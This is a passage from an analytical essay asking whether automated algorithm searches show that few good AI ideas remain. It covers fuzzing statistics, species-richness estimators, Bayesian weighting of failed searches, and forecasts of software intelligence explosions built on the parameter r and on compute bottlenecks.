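Automated software testing gives a more precise example. A fuzzer finds faults in software by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran one on a widely used image library and predicted how much of the library's code it would reach. After ten minutes it had reached 70.5%. The statistical forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer building on earlier inputs that reached new code. Evolutionary search also builds on its successes, so it can speed up suddenly after a flat period.

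Most of Böhme's other forecasts were accurate to within one percentage point. But even a smooth curve from a weak searcher can mislead if it is used to predict what a better searcher will find. In the dashcam experiments described earlier, Li fitted a curve to 172 random trials, and it levelled off at a score of 0.976. The language-model agents, which had a head start, had already reached 0.985, so the supposed ceiling was well below what the search space contained. Most of the improvement over the whole project came from fixing bugs in the surrounding software, so a faulty test accounted for part of the apparent limit.

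Finds can also grow slowly while much is left to discover. *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a rule for fuzzing, proposed by Böhme and colleagues, that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Under this rule, each doubling of the machines adds about the same number of bugs, so returns per machine fall steeply even while many bugs remain. *UltraFuzz* questions the rule because its own coordinated machines sped up the search by a factor greater than the number of machines.

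### Does a stronger searcher find more with the same budget?

If two searchers have the same search space, test and budget, any reliable difference in yield comes from the searchers. AutoML-Zero compared evolution with random search in this way.

The tuning experiments on Karpathy's code come closer to showing an exhausted field. Classical methods clearly beat random search, but stronger searchers added little after that. When Ferreira and colleagues ran their hybrid method with two versions of the same language model, the final error was 0.9766 with the small version and 0.9763 with one more than thirty times as large. They also saw no meaningful improvement from any method after about 300 trials. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better, so the 14 settings were probably nearly but not completely exhausted for five-minute runs.

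Such comparisons need repeated runs. Ferreira's team ran the evolutionary method CMA-ES three times, and its final error ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829. That spread is almost as large as the average difference between random search and the best classical method. If each method had been run only once, chance could easily have reversed the ranking.

It is also hard to know in advance which searcher is stronger. The language-model agent that could change only the 14 settings drew on far more knowledge of neural networks than random search did, yet it performed worse, so its failure was not evidence that the settings were exhausted. Equal budgets can also mislead, since Ferreira and colleagues counted the time spent training networks but not the time the language models took to choose what to try.

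A further weakness is that the stronger searcher may not exist yet. FFmpeg is a video library used by most browsers and phones, and according to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run one faulty line of its code five million times without detecting the flaw. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found it after 16 years. Anthropic says many of the bugs this model found were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest was 27. Repeated runs can miss such bugs because a faulty line may fail only on particular inputs. These cases show that weak searchers can miss something for decades in heavily tested software, but the comparisons didn't use equal budgets, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to insight.

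### Did others later find something nearby?

The location of a later discovery helps to identify why an earlier search missed it. If the discovery lies inside the old search space, the searcher or the test must have failed. If it lies just outside, as Muon does for the search that found Lion, the space was too narrow.

Lion lay outside the spaces of earlier searches. Chen and colleagues mention searches from 2017 and 2022 that built optimizers by combining a fixed set of ingredients, such as the gradient and its running average. Those searches could not change how an optimizer updates its running average, and Lion depends on such a change. People widened the space twice, first by letting programs change the running average and then by using matrix multiplication, and found a new optimizer each time. The second step helped language models far more than the first.

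Widening a search space in the wrong direction can make it look exhausted. Chen and colleagues also let their programs use loops, conditional statements and new functions, but left these features out after early experiments gave no better results. Those results were evidence only about these additions in a short search, not about matrix multiplication or richer programs in general.

This test's main weakness is that it depends on hindsight. Muon appeared within two years of Lion, but the five-colour question for the plane stayed open for nearly 70 years. If nobody finds anything, that may be because few people work in a field thought to be exhausted. Every search has also missed something if "nearby" is defined loosely enough. A later discovery shows that there was something left to find, but a single discovery is weak evidence of how much. Later researchers also often have more computing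 power, so they may find ideas whose value nobody could have measured at the time of the original search.

### How often do the same ideas come back?

A search that keeps finding the same few ideas has probably found most of those it can easily reach. Estimating how many remain is what ecologists call the unseen-species problem. In the early 1940s Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher estimated about 75, based on how many species Corbet had caught once, twice, three times and so on.

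Species caught only once or twice are the best evidence about what is missing. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that common species turn up in any reasonable sample, so they reveal almost nothing about the missing ones. Two simple estimates use this fact. Let n be the total number of finds, f₁ the number of ideas found exactly once, and f₂ the number found exactly twice.

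*Good–Turing estimation* gives the chance that the next find will be new:

chance of a new idea ≈ f₁/n

To see why, we can remove one find at random. The chance that its idea appears nowhere else in the sample is f₁/n. A find with such an idea would have been new if it had come last.

The *Chao1 estimator* gives a minimum for the total number of ideas:

total ≥ ideas found + f₁²/(2f₂)

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, use the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur, to derive the estimate of how many ideas remain unfound. Suppose each idea turns up λ times on average. The number of ideas found twice divided by the number found once should then be about λ/2, and the number found once divided by the number never found should be about λ. We can observe the first ratio, so we can calculate λ from it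 and then use the second ratio to estimate the number never found.

Suppose a set of independent searches makes 30 successful finds, covering 12 different ideas. Six ideas turn up once, three turn up twice, and the other three turn up four, six and eight times. Good–Turing puts the chance that the next find is new at 6/30, or 20%. For Chao1, the ratio of twice-found to once-found ideas is 3/6, so λ is 1 and about six ideas are missing:

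12 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 18

The true total is probably higher, because some ideas are harder to find than others and the hardest contribute almost nothing to either count. The statistician Anne Chao proved that the formula gives a lower bound for large samples. In simulations by Schmitz and Rahmann, simple estimates based on rare species tended to be too low when some species were much more common than others and the sample covered only 1–5% of the population.

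Counting repeated finds can also distinguish the small stock of ideas from the large one without any extra trials. If there are only 10 ideas, each turns up 2.3 times on average in 23,000 trials, so only about two of the nine ideas found would have turned up just once. If there are 900, nearly all nine would have. With no repeats, f₂ (the number of ideas found exactly twice) is zero, and the usual substitute for the missing term is f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, where f₁ is the number found exactly once. This gives 36 unseen ideas, which correctly suggests that most ideas remain unfound but is far below the true figure of 891.

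### When these estimates fail

The formulas assume independent finds, so researchers should count an idea at most once per evolutionary run, as the AutoML-Zero team did. Even large samples give unstable estimates when the searcher adapts. Böhme applied Chao1 to the image library, counting each route that an input took through the code as a species:

| Time running | Routes found | Found once | Found twice | Estimated total |
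|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| One week | 5,392 | – | – | 5,408 |

The 12-hour estimate was nearly 1,000 above the final one, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of routes the fuzzer later found. Still, the method correctly indicated that the fuzzer had found most routes by the end of the first day, which the number of routes alone could not have shown.

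Noise creates false one-offs. In biologists' genetic samples, a sequencing error can look like a rare species. In a search for algorithms, a false one-off is an idea that scored well once by luck. If three of the six one-offs in the worked example were flukes, only nine real ideas would remain and the estimated total would fall from 18 to 10.5.

The most serious limit is that these estimates cover only what the searcher can reach. Böhme notes that every statistical claim in his study holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and its types of change. He therefore separates a fuzzer's effectiveness, which is how many species its space contains, from its efficiency, which is how quickly it finds them. A searcher never finds ideas outside its space, so they don't affect f₁ or f₂, and estimates based on repeated finds can't measure how many of them exist.

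A search can produce mostly duplicates without having exhausted its field. In Lion's search, software recognised 89% of programs as duplicates of earlier ones in runs of 300,000, even though the space was infinite because programs could be any length. Many duplicates probably arose because each mutation changed only one statement, and by the end about 70% of statements had no effect on the result. The 89% also covers all programs, not just good ones. Most importantly, the search could not have found Muon, however many duplicates it produced.

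Comparing two searchers' lists has the same weakness. If two independent searchers each find 100 ideas and have only five in common, the estimated total is 100 × 100/5, or 2,000. If they have 99 in common, it is about 101. The search that found Lion also produced optimizers resembling AdaGrad and AdaBelief, which people had already designed. The two lists were not independent, because people had chosen the functions available to the search and had started it from AdamW, so the overlap makes the total look smaller than it is.

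### How much should a low yield change one's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a disappointing search deserves. Suppose a field is equally likely to be exhausted or rich. A weak searcher finds little in 95% of exhausted fields, but it also finds little in 80% of rich ones. The probability that the field is exhausted, given a low yield, is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%

Among 100 exhausted fields and 100 rich ones, 175 would give a low yield, and 95 of those would be exhausted. A low yield therefore raises the probability that a field is exhausted only from 50% to 54%. If the searcher were strong enough to find little in only 20% of rich fields, the same result would raise the probability to 83%.

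The following table uses invented percentages to show that the searcher's chance of missing a rich field matters most. The yield is low in every row, and only that chance changes.

| Chance of a low yield in a rich field | Probability that the field is exhausted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |

Evidence from several weak searches adds up slowly. Five independent failures of the 80% kind would raise the probability to 70%, and nine would match one failure by the strong searcher. But real searches are seldom independent. Many architecture searches used the same DARTS space and small images, so if one of them missed an idea, the next was likely to miss it too.

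A success can be much more informative than a failure. With the same figures, a weak searcher finds a lot in 20% of rich fields and only 5% of exhausted ones, so finding a lot would raise the probability that the field is rich from 50% to 80%. Primer's result therefore deserves more weight than a typical failed search, if its gains are real.

### Strong baselines and unpublished failures

A low yield is even weaker evidence of exhaustion when people have already improved the baseline, because they have often taken the small, immediate gains that a weak searcher can find. Such a searcher might then find little in 90% of rich fields, and its failure would raise the probability of exhaustion only to 51%. A searcher that can find less obvious ideas is less affected by this earlier work.

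A poorly tuned baseline distorts the evidence in the other direction, because a search can seem to succeed just by fixing settings that someone should have tuned beforehand. Suppose apparent gains then occur in 50% of exhausted fields and 60% of rich ones. An apparent success would raise the probability that a field is rich to only 55%, instead of 80%. Many of the claimed improvements on AdamW came from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline.

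Publication bias, the tendency to publish successes more often than failures, also makes yields look higher than they are. Suppose 5 of 100 weak searches find a gain in exhausted fields, and 20 of 100 do in rich fields. If researchers publish every success and one failure in five, readers will see 24 papers about exhausted fields. Five of those, or 21%, will report a gain, which is close to the true success rate of 20% in rich fields.

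Biderman and Scheirer describe research habits that have an effect similar to that of unpublished searches, which they do not count. Researchers rarely report how results vary between random seeds, so a good score may come from a lucky seed or from trying seeds until one works. Many papers on architecture search also compared new methods only with one another, not with random networks. In 2019 Saining Xie and colleagues trained networks whose connections came from random graph generators, and some matched the best published results. This should have cast doubt on the value of searching, but more than three-quarters of the 144 papers that had cited the work when Biderman and Scheirer wrote presented it as an example of successful architecture search.

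The record of automated search would probably look worse if it included the missing failures. But each additional failure by a weak searcher would change the odds only by a factor of 95 to 80, and by less if it came from a space that others had already searched. Some successes may also be missing, because a company that finds a much cheaper way to train its models has a good reason to keep it secret.

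## What the evidence implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Any forecast of how fast AI will improve once AI systems do the research depends on an assumption about how many good ideas remain undiscovered. If good ideas run out quickly, a huge automated workforce would produce a burst of progress and then very little. If they stay plentiful, progress could accelerate, because each improvement would make the workforce more productive. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, summarize much of this assumption in a single number, r.

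### How r decides whether progress speeds up

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI company whose AI systems do all the research while its supply of chips stays fixed. Progress can then come only from better software, meaning algorithms, training data and the programs built around a finished model.

In a toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI systems twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Because the workforce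 doubles each time, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling of efficiency takes less or more than twice as much work as the one before.

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let S be the efficiency of the software and R all the research effort so far. S then grows in proportion to R^r, which means that R grows in proportion to S^(1/r). The time for each doubling follows in three steps:

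1. To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one.
2. After each doubling, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra researchers gives 2^(1/r)/2, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 1.2, the exponent is −1/6 and each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, the exponent is 1/4 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take 30 days.

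| Doubling | Days if r = 0.8 | Days if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 36 | 27 |
| Third | 42 | 24 |
| Fourth | 50 | 21 |
| Tenth | 143 | 11 |
| First ten together | 738 | 188 |

The right-hand column, taken literally, implies infinitely many doublings within about 275 days. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point. The middle column is less reassuring than it looks, because software efficiency would still double six times in the first ten months, a 64-fold increase.

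The formula leaves out the effort wasted when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. To account for this waste and for the share of progress that depends on computing power, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, multiply the exponent by a factor p, which they put at about 0.3. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes 3% less time than the last, and with r at 0.8 it takes 5% more. The value of r still determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the change is much more gradual.

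### Estimates from the record of human research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people in the field, and got a most likely value of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch's central estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the amount of data reinforcement learning needs (1.6) and programs that solve logic puzzles (3.5). They put r for AI software at about 1 to 4 after allowing for kinds of progress these estimates leave out, then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made the historical gains while their computing power was growing every year.

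Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments one at a time, starting from the figure for image recognition.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't pick easy ideas at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
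| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and conclude that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating. But their final estimate of r is close to 1, and it depends on large adjustments. Each adjustment effectively multiplies the estimate, so without the first, which doubles it, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. They call their whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

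All these estimates come from the work of human researchers rather than random or evolutionary search, so they would be the same even if AutoML had found nothing. They measure how quickly improvements got harder to find for people who had insight, improving hardware and one another's published results.

The human record is also an imperfect guide to what stronger searchers will find. An r estimated from the 36 years of tiny gains in matrix multiplication would have been close to zero, and a forecast based on it would have missed OpenAI's much larger improvement in October 2026.

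### How much improvement is possible in total

A value of r describes how quickly ideas are getting harder to find at one moment. It doesn't measure the total stock of ideas left to find, which is the distance between today's software and the most efficient software possible. Two fields could have the same r today even if one is a hundred times further from its limits than the other.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that distance in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), starting from the first AI system that can do all AI research. They first compare training that system with human learning. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a person uses about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. They assume that training the AI system takes 10^28, which makes it 10,000 times less efficient. Because both numbers are uncertain, they allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

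They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible, and list several possible improvements.

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a human life provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
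| Combining the traits behind the best human minds | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

These multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between the AI system and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) had used a similar method and arrived at about 13.

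These are guesses about what is physically possible. The ranges for single rows span factors of up to 10,000, and the total is far larger than any gain on record. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. Even if an idea is possible, researchers, whether human or automated, might not find it in a reasonable time.

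In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so progress accelerates until that point and slows down afterward. Acceleration would last for nearly two orders of magnitude if the limit were 11 orders of magnitude away, and for nearly four if it were 22 away. The starting value of r therefore determines whether progress accelerates at all, and the total stock helps determine for how long.

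Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and found about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years' worth of AI progress within a year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years' worth. They mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude.

### When agents improve their own reach

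In these models, an automated researcher is equivalent to a human one, so better software just adds more researchers. Cunningham and Shetty object that today's agents are already cheap and plentiful but can't reach the harder ideas. In the self-improvement version of their apple-picking model, each generation of agents picks every apple within its reach, and the more apples agents and people have picked so far, the higher the next generation can reach.

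Let λ be the height the agents can reach, f(λ) the density of apples at that height, and β the extra reach that each apple provides. If a new generation reaches higher by a small distance Δ, it finds f(λ) × Δ more apples. Those raise the next generation's reach by β × f(λ) × Δ. This increase is larger than the previous one only if

f(λ) × β > 1

As an invented example, suppose each apple adds one centimetre of reach and a new generation of agents reaches 10 centimetres higher than the last. If there are 1.5 apples per centimetre, this generation finds 15, the next finds 22.5 on average, and the gains keep growing. If there are only 0.6 per centimetre, this generation finds 6, the next finds 3.6, and the agents stop after rising 25 centimetres in all, even if thousands of apples hang a metre higher.

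Progress without human help therefore depends on how many ideas lie just beyond the agents' present reach. A gap with no ideas in it would stop the agents, but people could help them get past it, because ideas that people find also extend the agents' reach. Cunningham and Shetty present the model as a proof of concept and give no measured values for f or β.

Blind searches provide little evidence about the density of useful ideas at the level of difficulty that matters here. They mostly found algorithms that were one or two small changes away from a working design, and the agents of 2026 can already find much harder ones. A comparison between successive agents is more useful. In the nanoGPT speedrun's optimizer track, Claude Fable 5 saved more than twice as many training steps as Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that ideas slightly too hard for the older model to find were not scarce. But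 this comparison doesn't give a value for β, because nobody knows how much a better optimizer for a tiny model adds to the next agent's ability.

### Unused ideas and diminishing returns

One reason to expect a high density is the amount of published research that nobody has put to use. Imported ideas accounted for far more of the progress in the nanoGPT speedrun than ideas invented for the contest. An automated researcher that had read the whole literature could work through many untried combinations before it needed to invent anything. Frontier companies also seem to keep finding improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that these companies regularly discover compute savings, most of them around 1.2-fold, some twofold, and occasionally one that is tenfold.

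Eth and Davidson also argue, more generally, that the limits of software are unlikely to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that match human researchers. Their reason is that humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and nothing suggests that the first is also the best possible.

However, many published ideas don't help, including most of the Transformer changes that Narang, Fedus and their colleagues reimplemented. A large literature may contain many good ideas that nobody has used and even more bad ones, and telling them apart takes experiments.

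Cunningham and Shetty, who stress diminishing returns, think that each new generation of agents would bring a one-off jump, after which further spending on the same agents would achieve little. Progress across the field might still look smooth because new models come out so often. Evidence from other fields gives this view some support. Eth and Davidson cite a broad survey of algorithms in which nearly half of the types showed almost no gain in efficiency on large datasets over several decades.

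Agents may also use up the easy ideas before they can replace researchers completely. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this would leave less for fully automated research to find and would lower r. They tested a version of their model in which automation arrives gradually, and their main conclusion held. But that version depends on many of the same guesses, so it tests one simplification and adds no evidence about the stock of undiscovered algorithms.

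Both camps can accept nearly all the search results in the earlier sections. They disagree about how ideas are distributed by difficulty above the level anyone has searched thoroughly, and the weak searches did not reach those difficulties.

### Whether experiments are the real limit

Some researchers think the supply of ideas matters less than the compute needed to test them. A company's automated workforce could propose a million new training methods, but the company would still have a fixed number of chips to test them on.

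In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher with 30 AI copies that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The table applies a standard economic formula to this case, with computing power held fixed and given the same weight as labour.

| Elasticity | Meaning | Total research input |
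|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Labour is a poor replacement for compute | 2 times as much |
| 1 | The case Davidson and Houlden assume | 30 times as much |
| 2 | Labour is a good replacement for compute | 240 times as much |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the total could never exceed twice the original, however much labour was added. The choice of elasticity therefore matters far more here than any plausible change in r.

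The evidence is divided on which case is right. Cunningham and Shetty say it is arguable how much scarce compute matters, and refer readers to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Whitfill and Wu (2025), who studied spending on labour and compute at four AI companies. In their basic model, labour and compute were good substitutes. In a second model, which accounted for frontier experiments getting more expensive as the largest models grow, they were complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu could not determine from the data which model is better.

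Josephson's article, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, supports the second model. Josephson and colleagues sorted past improvements to language models into those that help at every size and those that help only with a large amount of compute, then tested several on a model with 165 million weights. Three that help at every size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. These were a method that keeps the values inside the network in a steady range, a way of marking the positions of words, and faster code for attention. The largest past advances, above all the Transformer, were in the compute-dependent group and cut the compute needed at large scale by a factor of 10 to 50. Josephson estimates that this group accounts for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

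One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important as models grew.

The 99% figure is fragile because it describes one family of inventions. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances that Josephson and colleagues found were the Transformer and its derivatives. They also classified some improvements by reading the literature instead of testing them at several sizes. And the Transformer's advantage is visible in small runs, since it was already well ahead of the LSTM at the smaller size in the first section's comparison.

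Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the general worry about compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones, as OpenAI did for some properties of GPT-4 using models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI systems could find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. Work on prompts and fine-tuning needs little compute. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey, done for the AI 2027 scenario, in which researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by only 40%.

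Long training runs might cause delays even if experiments do not, since each new AI system can take months to train. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their model, the results did not change significantly.

Josephson replies that the "small" experiments of leading companies use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which would have been a lot a few years ago. On this view, mid-sized tests can reveal a compute-dependent idea, but only to those who can afford to run them.

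Josephson's finding also changes how to read the older automated searches, which judged their candidates on small proxy tasks. These searches would always reject an idea that slightly harms a tiny network but makes a large one ten times as efficient. Its d in the formula from the first section is therefore zero, and a search would not keep the idea even if it ran a thousand times as many trials.

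People who think experiments are the bottleneck have especially little reason to conclude from AutoML's modest gains that few good algorithms remain undiscovered. If most of the value lies in ideas whose benefits appear only at scale, small proxy tests would have missed most of it. But automated researchers would need large, expensive runs to recognise those ideas, which would slow their progress even if many such ideas remain.

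### Forecasts at the end of 2026

By late 2026 forecasters had evidence of AI systems doing research inside a leading company. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that AI developers regularly report how much of their research AI performs. Its main result was that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

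AI agents' share of research work can differ from their share of the discoveries. An agent could lead a quarter of all projects by running routine experiments while people came up with the most important ideas. The TasteVal submissions, for example, contained no wholly new components.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

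The estimate could be well off. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers can't check much of it because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

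The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecasts largely because of this assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather keep its AI systems and lose all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

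They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
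| Keeping only the runs of their full model that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods are less independent than the table suggests, because several use data from the same company and most extend a recent trend. If the true acceleration was near the bottom of METR's range, the last row in particular would no longer apply. The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), had focused on how much AI speeds up software engineers, with company revenue as an alternative measure.

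A doubled pace is evidence that AI research is not already exhausted, because extra effort would have achieved very little if hardly anything were left. But it doesn't show how much remains. A fishing fleet that doubles its boats can double its catch for several seasons while the fish are running out, so those catches are a poor guide to later ones. To learn how much is left to discover, forecasters would have to watch whether each further doubling of effort brings as much improvement as the last, which is what r measures.

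### If a forecaster used blind search

None of these forecasts uses the yield of random or evolutionary search over algorithms. Forethought's estimates begin with human research effort, and the AI Futures Project relies on the performance of AI systems and of the people who work with them. Davidson and Houlden come closest to an exception when they discuss natural selection. They argue that a blind search often misses the best design, as with the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it started. They treat this weakness as a reason to expect more undiscovered improvements, and it is part of their case for a learning algorithm 3 to 30 times as efficient as the brain's. The argument adds at most one and a half of their 16 orders of magnitude.

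A forecaster who wanted to count AutoML's results could start from Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance that progress would accelerate. Suppose, using the invented rates from the previous section's Bayesian calculation, that a weak search finds little in 80% of the worlds where progress would accelerate and in 95% of the others. One disappointing search would then lower the 60% to 56%. Further failures in the same narrow spaces would lower it by less each time, and a success such as Primer would more than reverse the change.

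Even that small reduction probably double-counts some evidence, because the estimates of r are based on the human record, which already reflects how hard it has become to improve a well-tuned design with small changes. The estimate of the total stock should hardly change, because a search that could not express Muon, and would have rejected an idea that only works at scale, provides almost no evidence about improvements several orders of magnitude away.

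The evidence should most change the narrower forecast of how much agents would gain from adjusting a well-tuned design with small, low-compute tests. The poor results from blind search and the nearly equal scores in the tuning experiments on Karpathy's code are both reasons to expect little gain. For other forecasts, the results of recent agents with access to large experiments deserve far more weight. If successive models with more insight and more compute found less and less, that would be a good reason to lower r.
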